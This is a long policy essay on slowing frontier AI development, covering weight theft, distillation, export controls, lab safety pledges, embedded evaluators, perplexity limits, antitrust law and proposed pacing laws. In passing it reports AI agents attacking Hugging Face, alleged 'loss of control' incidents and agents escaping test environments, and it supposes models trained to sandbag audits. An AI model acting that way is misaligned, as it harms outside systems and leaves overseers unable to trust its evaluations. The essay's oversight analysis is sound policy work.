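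Theft could undo the benefit of delaying a model's release, because a rival could steal the model before it is released. The Institute for Progress thinks that well-resourced states can already steal model weights and that AI companies cannot yet stop them. China would still need chips to run a stolen model widely and to train its successor. In *Why America Wins*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, China steals both finished models and research secrets but never fully closes the gap, mainly because it lacks compute. The scenario is a forecast, and a slower American pace would give a thief more time to use what it stole.

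Labs also struggle to stop rivals from copying their models' skill at agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software on its own. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. But a coding model's actions remain visible. ChinaTalk explains that Claude usually edits files and runs tests on the customer's computer, so a rival posing as a customer can record each step. The rival can then run the code to see which attempts worked and train on those. MiniMax's campaign focused on agentic coding and accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February.

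Copying matters more in AI than in most other fields because AI research is largely software work. If China copied enough coding ability to automate its own research, it would no longer need a leader to copy. Suppose automation doubles the speed of progress, and China, seven months behind, adopts it while the United States gives it up. China would gain a month on the United States every month and catch up after seven months.

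With fewer chips for experiments, China would probably gain less than that. It is also unclear how much automation speeds up progress. The Institute for Progress notes that Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration as of August, although Anthropic's own tests did, and METR's later estimate for Anthropic also points to faster progress. Still, the risk is serious enough that a long ban on automated research would be the most dangerous kind of slowdown to adopt alone, though it would also address the danger of recursive self-improvement most directly.

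### Can export controls buy time for safety?

Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them, so he wants to make the lead as large as possible. The Institute for Progress thinks stricter policy could extend the lead to more than two years. The United States and its allies make 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but China narrows the gap by buying, smuggling and renting American chips. Closing these routes and tightening controls on chip-making machines could raise the American advantage from ten times to well over a hundred times. Labs could then move compute from automated research to safety and security work with less fear of being overtaken.

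On 19 November, the United States began to restrict Chinese companies from renting compute abroad. Some overseas data centres that supply them with large amounts of advanced compute must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The rule could slow some developers considerably. Moonshot normally has a major release about every six months, but a person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the gap could grow to a year or more if the company lost all its overseas compute. Enforcement has worked before. After American pressure led Malaysia to require export permits for AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent, 80,000 Hours reports.

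Controls on chips and safeguards against distillation affect different stages of development. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told VOA that blocking distillation would affect updates to existing models sooner, while losing rented compute would do more harm to the large pretraining runs behind new flagship models. Chip controls also make distillation less useful, because a small model can learn only part of what a much larger one can do.

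Better security inside American labs would protect their lead without taking any chips away from China. The Institute for Progress cites an estimate of $277–345 million for a large, highly secure data centre, which is about 2 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The largest labs should therefore be able to afford security on this scale, and it seems less likely than chip controls to increase hostility.

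Opponents of export controls say the controls make the rivalry more hostile. Chinese commentators already treat Amodei's proposal as an attempt to contain China. The telecom analyst Ma Jihua said of American companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." The quote appears in *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), a summary of Global Times reporting by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Greater hostility could cancel the safety benefit of a longer lead, as in the Armstrong model.

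Controls also give Chinese companies a reason to buy Chinese chips. Alibaba will train more of its models on processors from its own subsidiary, according to *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, and Moonshot plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Production is still a serious obstacle. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, can use only a fifth of its output of one important type of AI memory. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI says the software for Chinese chips is unreliable and poorly documented, and expects developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, says 2027 will be a critical year for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

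Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants to sell China more chips so that Chinese developers keep using American technology. Nvidia would profit from those sales, and the Chinese government may not cooperate. It has effectively blocked imports of Nvidia's H200 chip, which the United States had approved for sale, to encourage companies to buy Chinese alternatives. China would therefore probably build up its own chip industry even if the United States relaxed its export controls, though perhaps more slowly.

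The controls are most useful for a slowdown that starts soon and lasts a year or two, while Chinese chips are still scarce. Over a longer period, they could undermine one reason to think the United States can slow down alone. If China used its own chips and no longer learned from American models, it would fall further behind at first, but it would not slow down just because American labs did.

A larger lead also makes AI safer only if somebody uses it for safety. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could regulate the pace of development, and nobody had a clear answer. She infers from current policy that the answer is "the larger, the better". A government that thinks this way will never consider its lead large enough to slow down. It could avoid this by deciding in advance how much of the lead it would give up for safety, and at what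 point it would speed up again.

### Is there a finish line?

The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that AI development is not a race, because it has no end point comparable to the Moon landing. A country that leads this year can trail the next. They point out that weapons have spread quickly to other countries able to build them, and expect AI to spread even faster through research papers, departing staff, copied outputs and espionage. Faster American progress can therefore speed up China's. They accept that countries have kept a lead for decades in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, but those depend on factories and manufacturing experience that a rival cannot easily copy.

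Arbel and Tokson also think lasting economic dominance is unlikely. Customers can switch between AI models easily, and many care more about price or reliability than about using the most capable model. Recursive self-improvement could produce a durable lead, but only if the gains kept compounding. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow the leader, so a rival would catch up soon after its own systems began to improve themselves.

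The best reply is that even a temporary lead can be decisive. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* imagines a country whose AI can break into any network that a weaker model defends. That country could wipe out savings in its rival's banks, and the rival could not respond in kind because the stronger AI would also protect the attacker. A few months of this advantage could do permanent damage, even if the rival later caught up. In a close race to build self-improving AI, a few months could also determine which country gains an advantage that the other cannot overcome.

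Arbel and Tokson accept that a country could "win" by using a temporary advantage to conquer or disable its rival. They call this a war of domination and want governments to say so openly if that is their aim. They also doubt that it would work against China, because many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks that AI could attack. Even a government that does not want such a war may fear that its rival does. This fear is a good reason not to fall far behind, but a weak reason to refuse a delay of a few months.

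## Can competing companies agree to slow down together?

Since 2024 the leading AI companies have made several joint promises about safety, but none limits how fast a company may improve its models. To slow down together, the companies would need to agree on a measure of progress and have a way to check one another's figures. They might also need a change in American competition law, which prohibits many agreements between rivals to hold back a product.

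### From Seoul to the White House

The oldest of these promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, is also the strongest on paper. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, signed the commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to define the level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level. But each company chooses its own limit and decides whether a model has crossed it, and nobody can penalise a company that breaks its promise. Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic promises to delay a dangerous model only while it has a significant lead. That is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which make no exception for competition.

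In July 2026, lab employees signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for government support for an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The letter did not commit any company to anything. Some signatories wanted more. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down", as quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). At about the same time, Altman said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare.

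In his essay of 12 September, Amodei explained why he supports slowing down now but did not in 2023, when campaigners called for a pause. Models then were too weak to carry out serious deception or a cyberattack, so researchers could have learned little from them about these dangers. Researchers can see the problems directly in today's models, and he thinks an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk.

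He proposed three steps, the last of them international. The first was to admit outside evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do whatever its rivals did. In the second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". This step depends on other companies, so it did not by itself commit Anthropic to anything. As Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Anthropic did delay its next model in November, but it did so unilaterally.

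Other chief executives replied within hours. Altman agreed about pacing and promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. None of them named a limit. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow down, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*), which would delay releases but not development.

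The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. In one page, each company promises to set up:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that stop them from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
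- a review of the controls by an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of its board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. But none of the accord's four layers limits the pace of development, and every company is "responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to the text quoted at length in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement doesn't create a common auditor or testing method. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor and still comply.

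Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The promise to meet is probably the most useful part for a slowdown, since it gives the labs an official reason to discuss common limits.

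### Evaluators inside the labs

An *embedded evaluator* is an independent expert who works inside a lab with nearly the same access as an employee. Labs have let outsiders test finished models for years, but outsiders can learn little from a finished model about how the lab trained it or whether staff followed the rules. Amodei writes that embedded evaluators can check this "at the level of nuts and bolts" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). If labs agreed to slow down, evaluators could also tell each lab whether its rivals were keeping the agreement. That reassurance might be enough to sustain the agreement if the labs are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to cooperate as long as the others do.

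Anthropic admitted six researchers from METR in October, and OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI. METR's terms come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and Apollo's come from Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

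| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Office space, company laptops, and about the same systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems; approved staff |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Internal Slack messages; substantive talks with other staff unless OpenAI knows first |
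| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings | Two reports; nothing learned from staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Redactions | Narrow categories only; METR may dispute them in public | Any confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo may explain the effect |

Anthropic's terms are much closer to the original pledge. The company also encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. At OpenAI, only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees at all, says Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She told Boise State Public Radio that such conversations matter because employees "tell you what you're missing".

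Apollo's rule about staff conversations has a similar drawback. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that OpenAI ignored a warning, but Apollo can see no written record of this. If OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. Readers would know that information was missing, but they wouldn't learn what the employee said.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. Zvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms do not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the terms as support for the White House accord, which is much easier to satisfy because it requires only some form of outside review. Zvi also writes that no one was forcing OpenAI to act, though it did have reason to look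 careful. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California had just sued the company, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

Of the other three organisations at OpenAI, METR will study alignment and monitoring, with a focus on the company's largest reinforcement learning run; Goodfire will examine the inner workings of models during training; and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. This work is useful, but none of the three has the job of checking how fast OpenAI is moving.

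Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for outsiders, and only METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's permission to publish. Before METR's deal, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. The fear is reasonable, because the details that explain why a model is dangerous may also help a competitor build one.

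Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic, since a large bank gets whole teams of examiners with decades of established practice. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Bank examiners also work for a public authority that can demand records and order changes, while METR can only look and publish, on terms it negotiated with the company it is examining.

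Labs also choose their own evaluators. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says that it gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. The article also says that Anthropic is paying Accenture, another of its evaluators, $1 billion over five years. The payment is the more serious concern, because an evaluator that depends on a lab for income has a direct reason to please it. Neither connection shows that an evaluation is wrong, but a rival deciding whether to slow down might want an evaluator it had helped choose.

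### When would everyone have to slow down?

Three years before Amodei's essay, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett designed a more specific agreement in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its research and development and notify the others, who would pause related work too. They would then study the danger, add safeguards, and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

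Alaga and Schuett consider four versions of the 2023 scheme. In the first, public pressure alone might persuade developers to pause. In the others, developers could sign an agreement, hire a single auditor to test all their models, or be required by law to take part. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which is a start towards a shared auditor, but neither lab has agreed to pause if METR finds a dangerous capability at the other. When OpenAI discovered in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the scheme might have led every lab to pause similar work at once, but instead each lab decided for itself whether and when to stop.

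On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different trigger in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, because even a well-behaved system could be beyond human control if nobody understood it. These limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show it had sufficient safeguards. For the first threshold, the main test would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

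They propose to measure intelligence partly by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text as a series of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. The better it predicts, the higher the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next. For each token in a test text, take the natural logarithm of that probability and drop the minus sign. The average of these numbers is the log-perplexity:

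log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability of the actual next token)

Suppose a model gave the first actual token a probability of one half and the second a probability of one eighth. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69 and 2.08, which average 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to that average, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

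In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives scores for several models. The table adds a score that Microsoft published later. The last column converts each score into perplexity, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.82 | 2.3 |
| OpenAI model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
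| Range in which Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

The differences look small, but Pachocki says that important new abilities appeared as the score fell, and that nobody knew in advance which would appear at which score. This is the best argument for using perplexity in an agreement. Tests for dangerous capabilities can catch only those that someone has thought of, while a perplexity limit could stop labs before they reached a danger they had not foreseen.

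Pachocki also lists four weaknesses:

- Developers use different test texts and train on different data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task that people care about.
- It misses improvements made after pretraining. In particular, models became far more capable when they learned to reason step by step, but this did not lower their perplexity.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible score. If it were 0.60, for example, going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error, although the score would have fallen by only about a tenth.

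Comparing models may be the easiest of these problems to solve. OpenAI tests its models on its own internal code, and a rival with different code or a different way of splitting text into tokens would get a different score. Microsoft could compare its model directly with OpenAI's only because it had OpenAI's test set and splits text in the same way. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests measuring error per byte of text so that the choice of tokens wouldn't matter. Labs would also need a shared test set, which an evaluator with access to several labs could keep secret to stop them from training on it.

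Improvements after pretraining are a much bigger problem. Zvi points out that the perplexity of OpenAI's models barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, even though the models became much more capable. If an agreement limited only perplexity, a lab that had reached the limit could therefore keep improving its models with reinforcement learning. Pachocki says the limit should use other measurements as well, but those will be harder to agree on.

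Neither OpenAI's leaders nor Pachocki set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. So the proposal binds nobody yet. But OpenAI did put itself at a disadvantage by publishing its scores, which show competitors where it stands. Altman wants labs to discuss perplexity as part of the accord's promise to set standards. Anthropic has said it prefers tests of specific capabilities. Since its share sale, it has also been in a legal "quiet period", due to end on 14 December, which may make it risky to publish new figures about its models.

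### Why a joint slowdown could be illegal

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In a typical illegal cartel, companies agree to produce less so they can charge more. A pacing agreement looks similar because rivals promise to improve their products more slowly than competition would force them to. Lawyers could describe it as an agreement "to restrict output or slow innovation", according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the American law firm Holland & Knight.

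Good intentions are a weak defence under US antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful. Agreements about research can be illegal too. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled the case. Unlike the carmakers in that alleged plan, AI labs would make a pacing agreement to protect the public, but they would still be agreeing not to compete on innovation.

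Some agreements between rivals are legal because they help competition more than they harm it. For example, a shared safety test could help customers compare products and decide which to trust. A cap on capability is harder to defend this way because it directly limits what customers can buy. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the legal risk for companies that do research together, but the law firm Holland & Knight says existing protections like this are only partial.

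On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's company, also known as xAI). They claim that the companies agreed to slow AI development, which could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's view that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026).

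The public statements alone look like weak evidence of a cartel. The consumers have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and executives can endorse the same idea without promising one another anything. Anthropic and OpenAI also kept releasing stronger models that autumn. But even a weak case can discourage cooperation, because defendants who lose a private antitrust case can owe three times the damage they caused.

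In a stag hunt, a clear and verifiable promise to cooperate works best, but under antitrust law such a promise between competitors is also the best evidence of an illegal agreement. One leading lab, for example, has said it expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if others near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". An article in Lawfare uses this statement to argue that the antitrust problem is most acute for a coordinated pause.

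### Sharing warnings is easier than agreeing on pace

Labs can do some useful things together without agreeing on how fast to go. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce US competition law, said companies could generally share information about cyber threats without breaking that law. They reasoned that details of an attack are usually technical and reveal nothing about a company's prices or plans. A lab that warns its rivals about a new way to get around safeguards, or about agents that escape their test environments, could make much the same argument.

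In July 2026, Senators Banks and Schiff proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for AI labs that share threat information (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) proposes broader cooperation, including joint safety tests and pooled resources. Such cooperation could make each model safer, but it would not stop any lab from racing.

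Sharing perplexity scores falls between issuing a safety warning and agreeing on the pace of development. The scores may help outsiders judge when a model could become dangerous, but they also reveal a company's progress to its competitors. A company that publishes its own scores takes less legal risk than a group of companies that agree not to build models scoring below 0.70.

Companies that want more certainty can describe their plan to the Justice Department and ask for a *business review letter*, in which the department says whether it currently intends to sue. This could work for a shared test or a common evaluator. But the letter does not stop private plaintiffs like those in *Buist* from suing, and the department can change its position. Congress would probably have to pass an exemption to give a pacing agreement firm protection.

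### Would an exemption create a cartel?

Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver that would let competing labs discuss joint limits on the pace of AI development, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026). Lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies have asked whether a waiver would strengthen the largest labs (PYMNTS, *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*). Hanley and Rao call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

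The Italian newspaper Il Foglio objects that requiring every developer to admit permanent evaluators would hurt Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic, which has already decided to pay for them. The newspaper's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) compares this to an old alliance in American politics, in which Baptists campaigned against alcohol for moral reasons and smugglers supported the ban because it was good for business. It says Anthropic plays both roles.

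The objection is strongest for rules that cost every company about the same, because a start-up has less revenue to pay for them. It is weaker for a limit on the most capable models, because a start-up that is far behind could narrow the gap while the leaders waited. Amodei's proposal could therefore reduce Anthropic's lead. However, a group of leading labs could use an agreement to save money on compute and raise prices, and their customers would have no better alternative. An exemption could guard against this by allowing labs to discuss safety thresholds but not prices, customers or spending, with officials present at the meetings.

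In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but does not want the companies to regulate themselves. A group of labs that sets its own limit can also raise it when it becomes expensive. Amodei partly agrees. He writes that regulation is the most effective way to pace AI because it also covers companies that refuse to cooperate, and he wants voluntary standards mainly because laws take time. If the government set the pace, the labs would not need an agreement that their customers could challenge in court.

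## What could a government require of all its labs?

When the law requires an American lab to delay a model, the lab doesn't fall behind other American labs, since they have to wait too. Foreign labs don't have to wait, because American law can regulate what a Chinese company sells in the United States but not what it trains in China.

A common rule also gives labs more to gain from cheating, because a lab that secretly keeps going while the others wait can build a lead more easily than in an open race. The law therefore has to cover things an inspector can check. The main proposals differ mostly in what the inspector would check.

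### What the law already requires

The European Union and three American states already regulate frontier labs, mainly by making them disclose what they do. The EU's AI Act applies its strictest duties for general-purpose models to those trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps in training. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes both state laws, along with Illinois's SB 315, as transparency laws.

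None of these laws limits how fast labs can develop AI. A lab can train as strong a model as it likes, as soon as it likes, if it documents the risks. The European Commission can order a dangerous model off the EU market, but the lab could still use that model internally to build the next one.

*It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) argues that the law should also cover research and testing, the stage when the summer's attacks happened.

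Amodei wants a federal law that adds to the state laws rather than replacing them. In passages that thezvi quotes, he says it should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that obeying it should not protect a company from negligence lawsuits.

### Amodei's five principles

In June, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed letting the government block the release of unsafe models. His essay of 30 November extends the proposal to training and internal use. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The table is based on the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an otherwise hostile article.

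| Principle | What it would stop | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before training and internal use | Starting a dangerous project without studying the danger | The lab writes it; evaluators or regulators see the sensitive parts |
| Testing and audits | Use of a model with unacceptable risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control or national security | A government agency or testers it licenses; the government can block the model |
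| Embedded evaluators | Hidden breaches of the rules | Government staff or licensed private organisations |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days | Immediate use of a much more capable model to build its successor | The law sets the first period; an agency can extend it |
| Pacing | Training or deploying models whose abilities outrun their safeguards, even if no disaster is imminent | An agency sets the thresholds and can block |

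A lab could satisfy the first principle with a long document that changes nothing. thezvi doubts that anyone could write requirements for a risk report that xAI or Meta could not game, and notes that Anthropic already has one safety framework for SB 53 and another that it treats as its real policy. An assessment made before training is also a forecast, and labs are often surprised by what a new model can do. The assessment would be most useful if it committed the lab to specific steps to take if the model turned out stronger than expected.

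The large labs already test their models, so the new part of the second principle is the power to block. A lab that wanted to pass could train its model to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, thinks auditors could usually catch this by training the model further on the tested tasks and seeing whether hidden ability appears. Licensing private testers is a bigger weakness, because if labs choose and pay their testers, lenient testers will get more business.

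A lab can admit embedded evaluators and still keep them away from the employees who know most. A statute could prevent this by setting one standard of access for every lab, instead of leaving each to negotiate its own. It could also impose serious penalties. Karpf (2026) argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that such penalties are what make bank supervision work.

### How much would the wait slow a lab down?

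Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from getting out of control, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek report on the essay.

The size of the slowdown depends on how much the new model would have helped. Suppose a lab needs six months to build its next model with the help of its current one, but only three months with a new one that doubles the speed of research. During a 60-day wait, the lab keeps using the old model and completes a third of the work. With the new model, it finishes the rest in two months. The job takes four months instead of three, so the 60-day wait costs the lab only 30 days. As long as the old model could not finish the job during the wait,

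delay = length of the wait × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up).

If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 90-day wait sets a lab back 45 days, and Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait sets it back seven. If the new model makes research ten times faster, the 90-day wait sets the lab back 81 days. The rule therefore has little effect while AI gives researchers modest help. It has a much larger effect if AI takes over most of the work, which is when Amodei most wants a way to slow down.

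But four months is still less than six, so under the proposed rule, the lab in this example would progress faster than it did before it had the new model. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, makes this objection in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). He says that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today". An agency could address this objection by extending the wait, if it were willing to.

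Labs could also get around the wait. It applies only to a "significantly more capable" model, so a lab could divide one large improvement into several small ones. Amodei would probably also exempt work on safety and security, but the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by a software developer, notes that in Anthropic's 14-day trial the company decides for itself which work counts as safety or security. If a law required the wait, an embedded evaluator could decide instead, but would need records of every job the new model had worked on.

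### Can an agency tell when a model is safe enough?

The fifth principle depends on judging whether a model's safeguards match its abilities. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows how to do this for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have no settled standard for rejecting a developer's argument that its model was safe, and they would face heavy pressure to let the work continue, so they would probably approve dangerous development.

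Westover also thinks that blocking models one at a time could slow a lab too late. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake only near the edge, with brakes that may be weaker than the driver expects. The waiting period partly addresses this concern because it applies to every large advance, even if nobody has shown the model to be dangerous. This is a good reason to treat the fourth principle as more than an addition to the fifth.

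### Limits on computing power and other designs

In the summer, the AI Futures Project, where Westover published his criticism, offered its own options for domestic pacing. The simplest is a temporary pause in improving frontier models, including unreleased ones. The government could enforce it by making labs use all their compute to serve customers, so any training would break the rule. Labs would keep earning money, but they could still find ways to run existing models more efficiently and prepare training data for when the pause ended.

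A longer-lasting version limits the share of compute that labs use to develop new capabilities. A lab would have to use at least 70 per cent to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving 5 per cent for everything else. To avoid arguments about what counts as safety research, the lab would have to publish nearly all the code and results from that 25 per cent. It could still do capability research there, but it would be funding work that benefits its rivals.

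Auditors can check these shares more easily than they can judge a safety argument. A lab could evade the limit by letting an outside company generate training data with the lab's model and sell it back, so the proposal also forbids labs to buy such data or to train on their customers' data. The limit is also a percentage, so a lab that doubled its data centres could double its capability research without breaking the rule. This weakness is harder to fix, because an absolute cap would prevent it but would shrink every year relative to the compute of foreign rivals.

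A government could also let labs use an AI in AI research only after a set time, perhaps nine months, has passed since it finished training. This resembles Amodei's wait but lasts nine months rather than two to three. In the earlier example, the new model would not speed up work on its successor, because the lab could build the successor with an older model in six months, before the wait ended. The AI Futures Project expects this rule to allow faster progress than limits on compute would at first, and slower progress once models are very capable. That seems better, since mistakes are likely to be most dangerous at the later stage and stronger models can help with safety research.

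The government could also make labs wait before releasing a model. This is easy to enforce because releases are public, but it would not slow work inside the labs, and a lab that waits can lose ground to competitors. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that this probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Under the nine-month rule, by contrast, the public could use a new model long before its developer could use it for research.

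The AI Futures Project would ideally have the government limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would require the company to keep that chance below a threshold. The group's example threshold is 1 per cent a month, which it admits is "enormously high". By comparison, American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours. Unlike a compute limit, a risk limit would reward a lab for choosing a slower but safer method. But assessors would have to credibly estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, and Westover's doubts about safety arguments apply to those estimates too.

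The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes much further than pacing. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until Congress passed comprehensive rules. A ban avoids arguments about the right speed, but someone would have to define the forbidden system and recognise it before a lab built it. Defining it is hard because models already outperform people at some intellectual tasks but not others. Amodei opposes even a pause, and thezvi wants him to say whether he would still oppose one that included every country.

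### Could Congress pass any of this?

The AI Futures Project believes the American government could require pacing today, though it accepts that some of its proposals may need Congress. A reader of its post replied that no existing law gives anyone this power. A rule that rests on a disputed reading of an old statute could spend years in court, so new legislation would be a much safer legal basis.

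In January, Democrats will have at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join every Democrat. Wiblin thinks this is possible because several Republican senators have led calls for AI rules and four in five Americans want safety rules even if they slow development. The president's veto is a bigger obstacle, since overriding it would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

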